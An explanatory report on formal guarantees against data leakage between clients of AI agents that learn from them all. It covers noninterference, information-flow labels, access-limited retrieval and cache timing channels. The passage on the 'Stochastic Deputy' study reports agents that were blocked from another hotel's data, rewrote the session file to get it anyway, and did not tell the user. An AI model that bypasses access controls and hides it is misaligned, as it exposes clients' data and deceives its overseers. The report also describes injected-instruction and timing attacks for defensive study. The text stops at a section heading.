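# Formal guarantees against leakage between clients in AI agents that learn from all of them

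## Agents that serve several clients and learn from all of them

Many AI agents work for more than one client. A customer-service agent may answer questions for thousands of shops, and a bookkeeping agent may keep the ledgers of every business an accounting firm serves. Such an agent does better work if it can use what it learns from one client to help the others, but some of what it learns is private and must not reach them. A "client" here is any person or organisation whose data the agent must keep from its other clients. Cloud engineers call this a tenant.

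Providers mostly deal with leakage between clients through contracts, filters and tests. A mathematical guarantee would go further, with a proof that limits what one client can find out about another, whatever it asks. The two most important such guarantees are noninterference and differential privacy. Noninterference, which comes from computer security, means that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see never changes what that observer sees. Differential privacy is looser and lets one unit of data change the probability of an output, but only by a bounded amount. How much either can do for an agent that learns depends on where the agent stores what it learns.

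### Where an agent keeps what it learns

A language-model agent is a language model with ordinary software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides that software into a harness, which turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as text, and a scaffold, which gives the model its tools, data sources and memory. The agent runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the outcome and plans again.

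The model inside an agent does not change while the agent works. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and from the text it is given. So an agent that reconciles a bank statement on Monday has no trace of it on Tuesday, unless the agent or its provider stored something that outlasts the session. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, describes this default. Each session starts fresh, and whatever state the agent built up disappears at the end. Learning means writing to a place that persists, which this report calls a carrier, and agents have three carriers.

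The simplest way for an agent to carry over what it learns is in stored notes. In Anthropic's product, these are text documents, up to 2,000 per store, that appear to the agent as a directory of files. The agent reads and edits them with the same tools it uses on any other file. A developer can create one store per end user or per team, or attach a single store of reference material to many sessions.

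Lessons and prompts can also carry information between clients. A lesson is a short reusable instruction or skill that a program, usually a language model, distils from the record of a past task. In *Who Remembers What?*, a paper from Amazon's cloud division, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) store each lesson's advice with the situation it applies to, the audience that may read it and a record of the tasks it came from. A prompt is the standing text that the model receives before each task, and a provider can rewrite it in the light of past failures. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a similar product feature, a job that reads an existing memory store together with the transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and new insights added. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives recurring mistakes and preferences shared across a team as examples of what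 the job finds. Unlike a note, which can stay with the case it describes, a lesson is meant for use in other cases, and a language model decides which parts of the original case go into it.

The last carrier is the model's weights. Cursor, which makes coding tools, retrains its Composer model on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, uses these to adjust all the weights, then tests the result and ships it. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison on live traffic, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

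The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) divides these differently, into parameters, prompts, memory and skills. It is simpler to treat prompts and skills as one category, because both are text that comes from earlier work and that later tasks load, so they raise much the same problem between clients.

*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a readable artifact can disclose a record word for word, whereas an attacker who holds a weight update first has to work backwards from it. Text is riskier in that respect, but a person can open a lesson file, find the line about a client and delete it. Nobody can do that with weights, even though attackers sometimes recover training text from them.

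Learning from several clients risks leaking information between them. Yang and colleagues argue for it because agents in different organisations keep meeting similar tasks and their successes and failures complement one another, yet each organisation's experience stays with its own data. Wang and colleagues measured a gain from sharing lessons across users and agents, which is some evidence that pooled experience is useful.

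### Products that already learn across customers

Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin. In 2025 the company announced on Fin's website that it would train its own models on the agent's successful conversations, so that each conversation improved the product "for your business, and for every business using Fin". It first targeted the step in which Fin picks and ranks articles from a customer's help pages before it answers. Intercom now uses custom models in various parts of the product.

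Doyle (2025), writing for Intercom in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, says the company trains only on conversations that Fin took part in. It first removes anything that identifies a person, as well as customer-specific references such as a company's name or address. Intercom automatically excludes several groups, including customers with European or Australian hosting and customers on trial accounts. Anyone else can opt out, and Intercom processes the request within 30 days. An outside firm tests the product every quarter, including for cross-customer exposure.

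These measures do offer protection, but more for identities than for secrets. The training data includes the help articles that Fin retrieved. Suppose one of those articles describes the discount that a shop gives to customers who threaten to leave. Removing the shop's name leaves the discount in the data, and a competitor who recognises the product range may not need the name. The quarterly test provides limited evidence because it can reveal a leak but can't set an upper bound on leaks that the testers didn't think to look for.

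Accounting has a closer match to the problem. Digits, which makes accounting software, offers Firm Models, which learn from the work an accounting firm does for all its clients. In Accounting Today's *Digits touts firm-specific AI models, new partner program*, founder Jeff Seibert describes the design as a layer cake. The bottom layer is a global model that covers everything, the new firm layer is in the middle, and the top layer is a model that trains only on one business's transactions. Seibert says of accounting firms, "Their work on one client now automatically benefits all their other clients." A firm needs at least 50 clients on the platform to get a Firm Model.

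CLA, an American accounting firm with nearly 9,000 people, is training a firm model that it plans to deploy to thousands of current and future clients over three years (CLA, 2026). The model learns from every transaction that CLA's staff or clients review, categorise or correct. The software as a whole has trained on 180 million transactions, according to Digits' *AI-Enabled vs. AI-Native vs. Agentic Accounting Software*.

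In its launch announcement, *Firm Models Are Here*, Digits promises that a firm's data stays "isolated to your firm". It does not promise isolation between the firm's clients, at least not in the firm layer, and could hardly do so, because that layer is meant to learn across them. The type of model reduces the risk to some extent. Seibert describes a predictive model that applies learned patterns to new transactions, and a business that sees only how the software categorised its own payments can learn little about anyone else's. An agent that writes free text and takes actions has many more ways to leak one client's data to another.

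Elsewhere the promises vary. Cursor states in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that it does not train on a customer's data when Privacy Mode is on, but may train on code, prompts and editor actions when it is off. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, switches AI training on by default and tells customers that their business data is "not stored in or retrievable from the trained model". Ambition, which makes sales-management software, states in *Does the AI Agent Use My Data to Benefit Other Companies?* that it does not use a company's chat history or performance data to improve the agent or to make suggestions to other customers. That is the easiest promise to keep, but it prevents the provider from improving its agent with that data.

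### A bookkeeper with three clients

Suppose a bookkeeping agent serves clients A, B and C, who all file taxes through the same government portal. While filing A's quarterly return, the agent finds that the portal rejects dates with the month first. While sorting A's correspondence, it finds that A plans to acquire a supplier, S, which B also buys from.

A would not mind if the agent remembered the date format when it works for B, but would mind very much if it remembered the acquisition. Nothing obvious shows which of the two is secret. Both came out of A's files, so a rule against reusing anything from A would discard the date format along with the secret. Usefulness to B does not separate them either, since a bookkeeper who knew that S was about to be sold would tell B not to sign a long contract with it. Wang and colleagues treat who can benefit from a lesson and whom it may reach without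 exposing its source as separate questions.

The secret can end up in any of the three carriers. The agent may write a note such as "A is acquiring S, expect legal invoices." It may draw a lesson about how to book the costs of buying a supplier and leave the names in as an example. Or the provider may retrain the model on A's sessions, which makes the model slightly more likely to mention an acquisition whenever S comes up.

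Now there are two ways for B to find out, and they call for different defences.

In one kind of leak, the agent reads client A's data while working for client B, either because it opens the wrong folder or because hidden instructions in one of B's documents send it there. Access rules address this failure. If the developer gives each client its own store and attaches only B's store to B's sessions, the agent cannot open A's notes during those sessions, whether it tries on its own or because someone tricked it.

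In the other case, the agent has already learned from A. When B asks its question, the information is in something B's session is allowed to use, such as the shared store of lessons or the weights. The access check passes because it tests only whether B may use that source and does not cover how the information got there. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe an example in a research group. An agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and parameters for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared "playbook". Later a colleague asks what the group is working on, and the agent's summary of the playbook reveals the first scientist's unpublished research direction. Bhattarai and Vu call the problem structural, because the agent writes down whatever improves its performance and has no mechanism for telling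 what is safe to share. The example is a thought experiment, but each step in it is ordinary behaviour for an agent with a shared memory.

Weights make the second failure worse because every client's question runs through all of them, whereas a store can keep each client's data in a separate compartment. Deleting A's folder afterwards doesn't help much either. Lin and colleagues note that after a source record is deleted, whatever the system derived from it must still be dealt with.

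Both failures breach confidentiality, which is the subject from here on. The reverse problem is one of integrity, where one client corrupts what the agent gives to the others. For instance, a client could slip a false instruction into a shared store that later sessions read as trusted memory. Anthropic warns developers about this danger.

### What a guarantee has to fix

HubSpot's sentence about data that nobody can retrieve from the model is too vague to prove or refute. It leaves out the means of retrieval, the number of questions allowed and whether a paraphrase counts. A provable guarantee must specify whose data it protects, who observes, what they observe and over what period. Lin and colleagues organize their survey around much the same dimensions, and Yang and colleagues include most of them in their definition of leakage.

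A business wants a client-level guarantee, which protects everything it has ever contributed, taken together. Yang and colleagues define leakage by comparing the outputs from two datasets that differ in some small, fixed way, such as by one trajectory, the log of a single task. Protecting single trajectories is far too little for A, because its planned purchase of S may show up in a lawyer's invoice, a loan application, a dozen emails and the minutes of a meeting, and hiding any one of these would not hide the purchase. Lin and colleagues make the same point about personal facts, noting that a guarantee for single records becomes weaker as a fact appears in more of them.

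In the bookkeeping example, the observer is B, C, or the two of them combining what they see. It is not the provider, which already holds all three ledgers and which A has to trust. The choice of observer changes both the mathematics and the engineering. Yang and colleagues study a setting in which each organisation keeps its raw data and sends only updates to a coordinator, so they measure leakage from the uploads. A method that protects A from B may give A no protection from the company that runs the agent.

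B can observe more than the text of the agent's answers. Lin and colleagues use the example of a scheduling assistant that remembers a user's medical restriction. The cloud host can see that the assistant looked something up, the booking service can see which time it chose, and a later session can recover the restriction from a summary. The bookkeeping agent can leak information in similar ways. If it starts to steer B towards shorter contracts with S, it reveals something to B even if it never mentions A. B learns more if it can read the lessons directly, and the most if the provider lets it download the weights.

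That leaves the period. Yang and colleagues write everything that client $k$ sends out as one transcript,

$$M_k(\mathcal{D}_k) = (\Delta_k^0, \dots, \Delta_k^{T-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the client's private data, $\Delta_k^t$ is what it uploads in round $t$, and the guarantee has to cover all $T$ rounds at once. The same goes for an agent that keeps learning. At a new version every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace, a model would go through about 1,750 versions in a year, and a curious client could put the same question to each and watch for the answer that changes. Leaving the service does not close the period either. Intercom's opt-out stops the company from making further training data out of a customer's conversations, which is a promise about future models. It does not cover what earlier ones have already learned.

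## Noninterference and designs that keep clients' learning apart

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982, when computer security had many "security models" but no settled way to state what a particular system was supposed to guarantee. They proposed separating the policy, a short statement of what must hold, from the description of the system. *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on their paper, lists the steps that follow: work out what a community of users needs, write it down as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement.

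Their requirement compares two histories of the same system. In one, everybody uses it as usual. The other is identical except that one group of users, $G$, never gave any commands. If the remaining users see the same thing in both histories, $G$ does not interfere with them. Write $\text{out}(w, u)$ for what user $u$ sees after the sequence of commands $w$, and $\text{purge}_G(w)$ for that sequence without $G$'s commands. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if, for every $w$,

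$$\text{out}(w, u) = \text{out}(\text{purge}_G(w), u).$$

In the bookkeeping example, $G$ is client A and $u$ is client B. B's screen must look exactly as it would if A had never signed up. None of A's facts may affect what B sees, so nobody needs to decide which ones are secret. The requirement applies to what B sees regardless of which files the agent opens, so it also covers leaks through shared lessons and weights, which an access check misses.

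### A definition for systems that learn

The 1982 version of noninterference assumes that a machine always responds to the same commands in the same way. A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ even when nothing about A has changed. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares probabilities instead of single outputs.

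Let $D$ be all the data the system holds. Each item $d$ has a label $\ell(d)$, the set of users who may read it. For a group of users $U$, the part of the data that every member may read is

$$D_U = \{d \in D : U \subseteq \ell(d)\}.$$

Let $f(x, D, U)$ be the system's random answer to the query $x$ on behalf of $U$. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every group $U$, query $x$, set of possible outputs $S$ and pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$,

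$$D_U = D'_U \implies \Pr[f(x, D, U) \in S] = \Pr[f(x, D', U) \in S].$$

So if two datasets agree on everything B may read, B's answers have the same distribution under both.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent holds A's email about buying the supplier S, B's current contract with S, C's ledger, and the tax portal's published instructions. Only A may read the email, and B may read only its own contract and the instructions. A second dataset is identical except that A's email calls the purchase off. B asks whether to sign a three-year contract with S. If the agent would recommend signing 70% of the time with the second dataset, it must do so exactly 70% of the time with the first. A drop to 69% violates the definition, even if no answer ever mentions A. The definition therefore rules out the agent that quietly steers B towards shorter contracts.

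$U$ can contain several users because Wutschitz and colleagues had shared documents in mind. If B and C write a document together, the agent may use only what both can read. A larger audience can therefore only shrink the available data:

$$D_{U \cup V} = D_U \cap D_V.$$

B and C might also ask their own questions and secretly compare the answers. Each answer still depends only on data its recipient may read, so as long as the system draws fresh randomness for each answer, they learn nothing about A beyond what their own files contain.

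The guarantee holds even against the adversary Wutschitz and colleagues assume, who can inspect the model's parameters and ask it anything but has to log in under its real identity. This adversary gains nothing from membership inference (guessing whether a particular record was in the data), because the record has no effect on anything it sees. If every client can read the data it contributed, the guarantee is equivalent to differential privacy with ε = δ = 0.

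### Why the property excludes learning across clients

A short argument shows how much this costs. Let B score the agent's answers however it likes, for example by accuracy, tax saved or hours saved, and call the score $q$. Take the full dataset $D$ and a stripped copy that keeps only $D_{\{B\}}$, the items B may read. The two agree on everything B may read, so by the definition B's answers have the same distribution under both. Equal distributions have equal averages, and therefore

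$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(f(x, D, \{B\}))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[q(f(x, D_{\{B\}}, \{B\}))\big].$$

The left side is how well the agent serves B when it holds the private data of all three clients. The right side is how well it would serve B if it had never received private data from A or C. The two sides are equal, so data that B may not read cannot improve B's results.

The equation holds separately for every possible state of the world, including those in which A's email is true and S is about to be sold. Advice that took the sale into account would then be better, but the agent still gives B good advice exactly as often as it would have without the email. A smarter model doesn't help, because the proof makes no assumption about how $f$ works.

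The result applies to the date format as much as to the acquisition, because the definition does not exempt harmless private information. Any benefit of Digits' Firm Models that comes from other clients' private records is technically interference, though clients might happily accept it. No provider can offer strict noninterference between clients and also an agent that improves for each of them by learning from the others' private data.

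The equation also means that a false instruction in A's private notes cannot make B's results worse. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that the same property can protect integrity if each label also records how trustworthy its data is.

B can still legitimately benefit from public data as well as its own files. The portal's published instructions belong to $D_{\{B\}}$, so the agent can learn the date format there and use it for everyone. It can also use a base model trained only on public text for every client. The agent may also learn from B's own work. If it doesn't find the instructions, it will discover the date format when the portal rejects B's first return, so isolation in this case leads to one rejected return per client.

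The last route is declassification, which means deliberately letting information reach people its label excludes. A, or someone A has authorised, could relabel the sentence "this portal wants the day before the month" so that everybody may read it. The sentence then becomes part of $D_{\{B\}}$, so the proof allows it to affect what B sees. All the risk then lies in the decision to relabel, and noninterference doesn't help with making that decision.

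The provider's own staff can also carry information between clients. If an engineer reads the log of A's rejected return and corrects the prompt that all clients share, information moves from A to B. This violates noninterference if the system $f$ includes the engineer. Otherwise, the engineer has declassified something, perhaps without noticing. Software companies routinely fix bugs from customers' error reports, and providers seem unlikely to give that up.

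### Separate models and restricted retrieval

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to start by discarding the data the client may not read, so that $f(x, D, U) = f(x, D_U, U)$. Two datasets with the same $D_U$ then give the computation the same input, so the outputs have the same distribution.

Giving each client its own model keeps their learning apart during training. The provider copies a model with public weights and trains the copy on B's data alone. Three clients who share no data need three models. The number grows quickly when clients or employees share some data, because each combination of readable data then needs its own model. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, put the total at up to $2^m$ models for $m$ separately controlled bodies of data, which is more than a million when $m$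 is 20. Changing access is also slow, because if B loses the right to read a document, the provider has to retrain B's model to remove the document's influence.

Retrieval limited by access rights keeps clients' data out of the weights. The provider trains one model on public data. When client B asks a question, the software searches only the documents and notes whose labels allow B to read them, and puts the best matches into the prompt. A change to a label takes effect at the next search. Most agents with stored notes could satisfy noninterference this way, provided that every note carries the right label. If the agent writes "A is acquiring S" while working for A and labels the note as readable by all, a search for B can return it even though the formal property still holds.

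*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), a paper from Red Hat, measured leakage with and without this restriction. The experiment put 300 synthetic documents from three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) in a shared index, then sent queries from one tenant that asked for another's documents. With no access filter, 98–100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, because search engines rank by relevance regardless of permissions. With the filter, none did, including 90 queries that tried to get the system to ignore its rules. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search, compared with the several seconds then spent generating text.

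Some search backends can apply the access filter during the search. Others first find the best matches across all clients' documents, then discard those the user may not see. Arceo and Narsing found that this second method never returned a forbidden passage but lost the user's own documents as the index grew. The share of relevant documents among the top five results fell from 100% with 100 passages in the index to 0.2% with 50,000, because other clients' passages had filled the shortlist.

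They treat this as a loss of search quality and recommend backends that filter during the search. It also violates noninterference. Suppose A has stored hundreds of documents about S. When B searches for S, A's documents crowd B's own contract out of the shortlist, and the software then deletes them. B sees none of A's text, but the unexpectedly empty result gives B reason to suspect that someone else is very interested in S. A test that only counts forbidden passages would miss this leak.

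### How much quality the separation costs

Wutschitz and colleagues compared four ways of building a writing assistant on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. They used two collections of scientific articles, one of journal papers and one of preprints, and treated each author as a user with access to the papers they had written or co-written. The assistant saw the first part of an abstract and had to predict the rest. They measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain the model is about each next word fragment, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely options.

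The table gives results for all four designs on the same 50 randomly chosen abstracts from each collection, with a quarter of each abstract as the prompt.

| Design | Satisfies noninterference | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, no private data | Yes | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| One model fine-tuned on every article | No | 9.97 | 13.5 |
| A model fine-tuned for each abstract's authors | Yes | 8.39 | 10.3 |
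| Retrieval from articles the authors may read | Yes | 7.77 | 8.00 |

The two separated designs ranked in the same order with longer and shorter prompts. The single model that learned from all clients was barely better than the public model on journal articles and worse on preprints. The best design in this experiment satisfied noninterference, so requiring it did not reduce performance.

Part of the advantage comes from the set-up, which let the model retrieve text from the body of the article whose abstract it was predicting. In a separate run on the full test sets, Wutschitz and colleagues let the assistant retrieve only other articles by the same authors. The gain was smaller but still clear, with a perplexity on journal articles of 9.50, against 10.5 for the public model. Retrieving articles by a random unrelated author made predictions slightly worse than no retrieval.

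The task also favours separation because an abstract depends mostly on facts about one paper, which its authors already have. An agent that files tax returns also needs facts about its client, but it must know how the portal behaves too, and it can learn that from any client's work. Wang and colleagues' gain from shared lessons is a better guide to the value of sharing this second kind of knowledge. So the experiment supports keeping clients' facts apart, but it is weak evidence that keeping their lessons apart loses nothing.

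### One expert module per security domain

Retrieval works for facts that fit into a prompt, but it is a clumsy way to teach a model a writing style or the conventions of a large codebase. Tiwari and colleagues wanted the benefits of training without a separate model for every combination of permissions. They divide the training data into security domains, each with a single access rule, and train a small add-on to the model, called an expert, for each domain. An expert consists of a few extra layers inside each block of the network. The other weights don't change after public training, so each domain's data influences only its own expert.

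When a user sends a query, the system picks the few experts (three by default) that best suit the query from those the user may access. It then blends their predictions. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the component that selects the experts learns from all the training data, so its choices can reveal something about domains the user cannot read. Tiwari and colleagues therefore rank experts using only information from permitted domains. One method compares the beginning of the user's text with a numerical summary of each permitted domain. A faster method for large numbers of domains sorts them into clusters in advance and searches only the closest cluster.

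The faster method seems not to meet the paper's own definition. It recomputes the centre of each cluster from the permitted domains at query time, but it forms the clusters beforehand from the summaries of all domains. A change in A's data could therefore move B's permitted domains into different clusters and change which experts answer B. The effect is probably tiny, but strict noninterference rules out even tiny effects. The slower method avoids this problem.

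The tests used GPT-2 on comments from 50 subreddits, each treated as a domain, and Meta's OPT model on 79 code repositories. With access to all domains, the design had 38% lower perplexity than the public model on the comments and 44–62% lower on code, depending on the programming language. Fine-tuning a model on all the data with no protection lowered perplexity by 48% on the comments and roughly 75% on code. The design added at most 1.9% to response times and 13% to memory use per graphics processor. The response-time figure assumes three processors running in parallel, one for each expert, so the design needs about three times as much computation.

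The headline gains are for a user with access to all 50 domains, which no client of a bookkeeping agent would have. With only one accessible domain, the average improvement on the comments was 11.5%. That figure understates what B would get, because the average includes many texts from domains the user could not access. When Tiwari and colleagues trained experts on the five largest domains and tested each on its own domain, perplexity fell by 30–70%. A client with plenty of its own data could do well under this design, but a new client with no data would get little more than the public model.

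Tiwari and colleagues consider one expert per person too expensive for a service with millions of users. The design is more plausible for a firm with a few hundred business clients.

### Memory that belongs to an account

Consumer and business assistants mostly follow the retrieval design. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) surveyed how three products separate users' long-term memories. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to the account that created it. Mem0, a memory service that developers build into their own agents, keeps all users' memories in one physical database and separates them by filtering on user, agent, session and application identifiers.

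Anthropic now turns Claude's memory on by default for individual plans and shares it between ordinary chats and its Cowork agent when Cowork runs in the cloud. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owner decides whether memory is available.

An account often does not correspond to a single client. If an accountant looks after clients A, B and C from one account, account-scoped memory keeps the accountant's notes from other accountants, but A's notes can still reach B's work. Separating the clients requires a finer boundary, such as one memory store per client. The firm has to set this up because the provider's software cannot infer it.

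Account isolation also restricts only what the agent reads from memory. Gao and colleagues found that private memories can still leak when the agent includes them in requests to outside tools.

### When the model chooses the client

The formal definition assumes that $U$ is supplied from outside the system, so the system already knows whom it is working for. In many real agents, the language model supplies that information by filling in a customer number when it calls a tool. The tool checks that the user is entitled to that customer's data, then returns it. This is sound practice for ordinary software, whose code determines which number it sends, but a language model's choice depends on everything in its prompt, including documents that outsiders wrote.

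Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this on the hotel software that their own organisation runs. The agent's user was entitled to the data of three hotels but was currently working on one. In the first version, the booking tool had a field for the hotel number and checked it against the user's entitlement. The second version removed the field, and the tool took the hotel from the session. The third kept the field and added an instruction telling the model never to look up any hotel but the current one.

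In the most revealing case, the user made an ordinary request for the same figures from another hotel, to compare them. With the hotel number in the tool, models tried to fetch the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned it every time. Nothing malfunctioned, since the user was entitled to data from all three hotels. The check covered the user's general rights but could not test whether this task should cross from one hotel to another.

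Three versions of GPT-5.6 declined all 15 of these requests, while Claude, Gemini and an older GPT model complied every time. None of the 33 trials with the added instruction produced a leak. This is encouraging, but it is only an estimate of the models' behaviour. The upper confidence limit on the leak rate is 10%, and a new model release could change the rate.

Once the field was removed, no model got another hotel's data through the tool. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the comparison request, the agent got the data another way. The test harness stored the current hotel in an ordinary file, and some agents with command-line access rewrote the file or made a new one. Eleven of the 12 were Gemini agents, and none of the 12 told the user what it had done. Baig and colleagues' product instead carries this information in a cryptographically signed token, which an agent can't forge. They showed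 that the live system rejects altered tokens but did not test the whole path with a valid one.

The bookkeeping agent resembles the user with three hotels, because the accounting firm is entitled to see the files of A, B and C. A signed credential that covers all three would still let the agent mix them. To meet the definition, the firm's software would have to issue each session a credential for only one client, and prevent the model from choosing the client or accessing the credential.

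### What B can observe besides the answer

A proof of noninterference covers only the outputs in its definition. Tiwari and colleagues include the point at which the text ends, but neither they nor Wutschitz and colleagues include response time. Response times can leak information from one client to another because model providers reuse computation across requests.

Before a language model answers, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers for each word fragment in the prompt. Serving software caches these numbers and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how sharing this cache between clients can leak information. The software looks up entries by their text alone and does not record who sent it. If client A recently sent a particular text, client B's request with the same opening runs faster,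 and B can conclude that somebody else has used that text.

In the bookkeeping example this leak is narrow. B would have to guess the text exactly, starting from its first word, and *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) found that a busy server reveals only texts of at least a few hundred fragments. A private email about S is therefore safe in practice. A standard contract or a known public report is less safe, and B might learn enough just from finding out that another client of the same firm has recently uploaded S's annual report.

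Access-limited retrieval does not prevent this, since B receives the right words. Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude timing and cache channels from their guarantee, along with whatever the model's weights retain from training. In principle, the remedy is to widen the definition so that the output includes everything a client can observe. Sun and Xiao do so, counting the arrival time of every word fragment, the bill and any refusals as output.

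With the wider definition, the earlier proof about knowledge also applies to speed. Sun and Xiao call this result "Benefit is a signal". If nobody can detect that other clients' texts are in the cache, no client gets faster answers because of them, and only the provider keeps the savings. They also prove a version for small leaks. Let ε be the largest possible difference between an observer's chance of correctly saying that a text is cached and the chance of saying so wrongly. If $k$ other clients have used the text and a client's benefit can vary by at most $R$, sharing can change the average benefit by at most $Rk\varepsilon$. With delays capped at 10 seconds, five other clients and an ε of 0.01, the change is at most half a second.

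This theorem applies when clients stay within their rate limits and the model's processing time does not depend on the content of the text. That excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different words through different parts of the network.

The provider cannot fully hide the savings by delaying the faster answer to its usual time, because the saved work still lets other requests in the queue finish earlier. Random delays have to be at least about ten times as long as the effect they hide. Sun and Xiao prove that a single server could hide everything by releasing each answer at the moment it would have appeared without sharing, but the clients then gain nothing. Their proof also requires the server to compute each answer independently of the other requests it handles at the same time. The current version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, does not guarantee this, so even the wording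 of B's answer might depend slightly on what A is doing.

Separate caches are the simpler solution. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a different defence, describes a private cache for each user as the most direct one. This removes timing effects between users but prevents them from reusing each other's cached text. Commercial providers generally separate caches by organisation, workspace or account, so if the accounting firm sends the work of A, B and C through one account, the model provider sees one customer and may let all three share a cache. vLLM lets the sender add a value to each request that keeps its cache entries apart from others. The firm has to set that value itself, because only its own software knows which client each request belongs to.

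## Labels that follow client data into an agent's memory

Access-limited retrieval protects A only if every note carries the right label, which it does not ensure. Information-flow control does, by attaching a label to every piece of data and computing the label of anything new from the labels of its inputs, so the agent does not choose the labels of its own notes. It also blocks any output whose label excludes the recipient.

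### Sets of readers as a lattice

The rules for combining labels go back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Denning gave every file, variable and user a security class, specified which classes information may flow between, and defined an operator that yields the class of anything computed from several inputs. From a few consistency requirements, she derived that the classes form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound (their join) and a greatest lower bound. Sandhu's tutorial *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) treats her axioms as the theoretical foundation for the labels used in military and government systems.

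In the bookkeeping firm, the labels can again be sets of permitted readers: {A} for A's email about buying S, {B} for B's contract with S, and {A, B, C} for the tax portal's published instructions. The firm's staff can read everything, so the labels leave them out. A label is stricter if it has fewer readers, and the join of two labels keeps only the readers they share:

$$\ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_2 \iff \ell_1 \supseteq \ell_2, \qquad \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 = \ell_1 \cap \ell_2.$$

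Three clients give eight possible labels. The loosest is {A, B, C} and the strictest is the empty set, which nobody may read.

Denning's case for the join rests on two requirements. A result may go nowhere that one of its inputs may not go, because otherwise a program could pass on a forbidden value by adding zero to it. And if two values may each go somewhere separately, so may their combination. The rule extends to any number of inputs and does not depend on the function $f$ that combines them:

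$$\ell\big(f(a_1,\dots,a_n)\big) = \ell(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(a_n).$$

This suits language models well, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt a model used. The standard rule for a model call is therefore that the output takes the join of the labels on everything in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google and several universities and companies, lists separating sources inside a model as an open research problem. It also counts the labelling software among the parts that everyone has to trust.

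Information can also flow through a decision. In Denning's example, a program sets $b$ to 0 if $a$ is 0, and otherwise leaves $b$ alone. If $b$ was initially nonzero, anyone who reads it afterwards knows whether $a$ was 0, even when the program never touched $b$. Similarly, if an agent cancels B's reminder only if A's email mentions a purchase, B learns something about the email even when the reminder stays in place.

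### From a tool result to a blocked message

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to an agent in FIDES, a system that controls the traffic between the language model and its tools. FIDES keeps one label for the whole conversation. The user's request and the standing instructions start with the loosest label unless the developer sets another.

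Each time FIDES calls the model, it labels the response with the join of all the labels in the context. If the response is a request to run a tool, FIDES checks the request against a security policy and stops the task if the request violates it. Otherwise it runs the tool and labels the result with the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. In the basic version, the result then enters the context, and the context's label becomes at least as restrictive as the result's.

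Suppose an accountant asks the agent to prepare a message to B, and the agent reads the following items in order.

| What enters the context | Clients who may read the source | Clients who may read anything the model now writes |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's request | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| The portal's published instructions | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| B's contract with S | B | B |
| A's email about buying S | A | Nobody |

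The confidentiality policy permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents. With the contract in the context, the agent can write to B but not to C. Once A's email is also in the context, the agent can't write to any client, even to tell B about the date format.

To avoid this, the full version of FIDES hides results. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The agent can then attach B's contract to a message to B without reading it, and the context stays public. Costa and colleagues also let the agent ask a second, isolated model about a hidden value. That model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label records how much information the format can carry, and a policy may let a one-bit answer through. This is a form of declassification, and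 one bit is enough to reveal whether A is buying S. Hiding results does little to help the agent learn, because a model has to read a record before it can distil a lesson from it, and the isolated model's output keeps the record's restrictions.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a property weaker than noninterference. It covers the movement of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, the agent might read A's email and, because of it, send B a warning already stored in a variable B may read. The text of the warning passes the check, but B can infer something about A's email from its arrival. Costa and colleagues consider enforcing noninterference too severe because, roughly, once any tool had read restricted data, no tool could write anywhere less restricted. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing.

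FIDES checks tool calls but treats the final reply to the user as harmless. That default makes sense for a personal assistant whose user owns the data, but it needs changing for an agent that talks to clients directly, because a reply to B could reveal A's secret. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can move the check so that it covers replies.

### Labels that outlast the session

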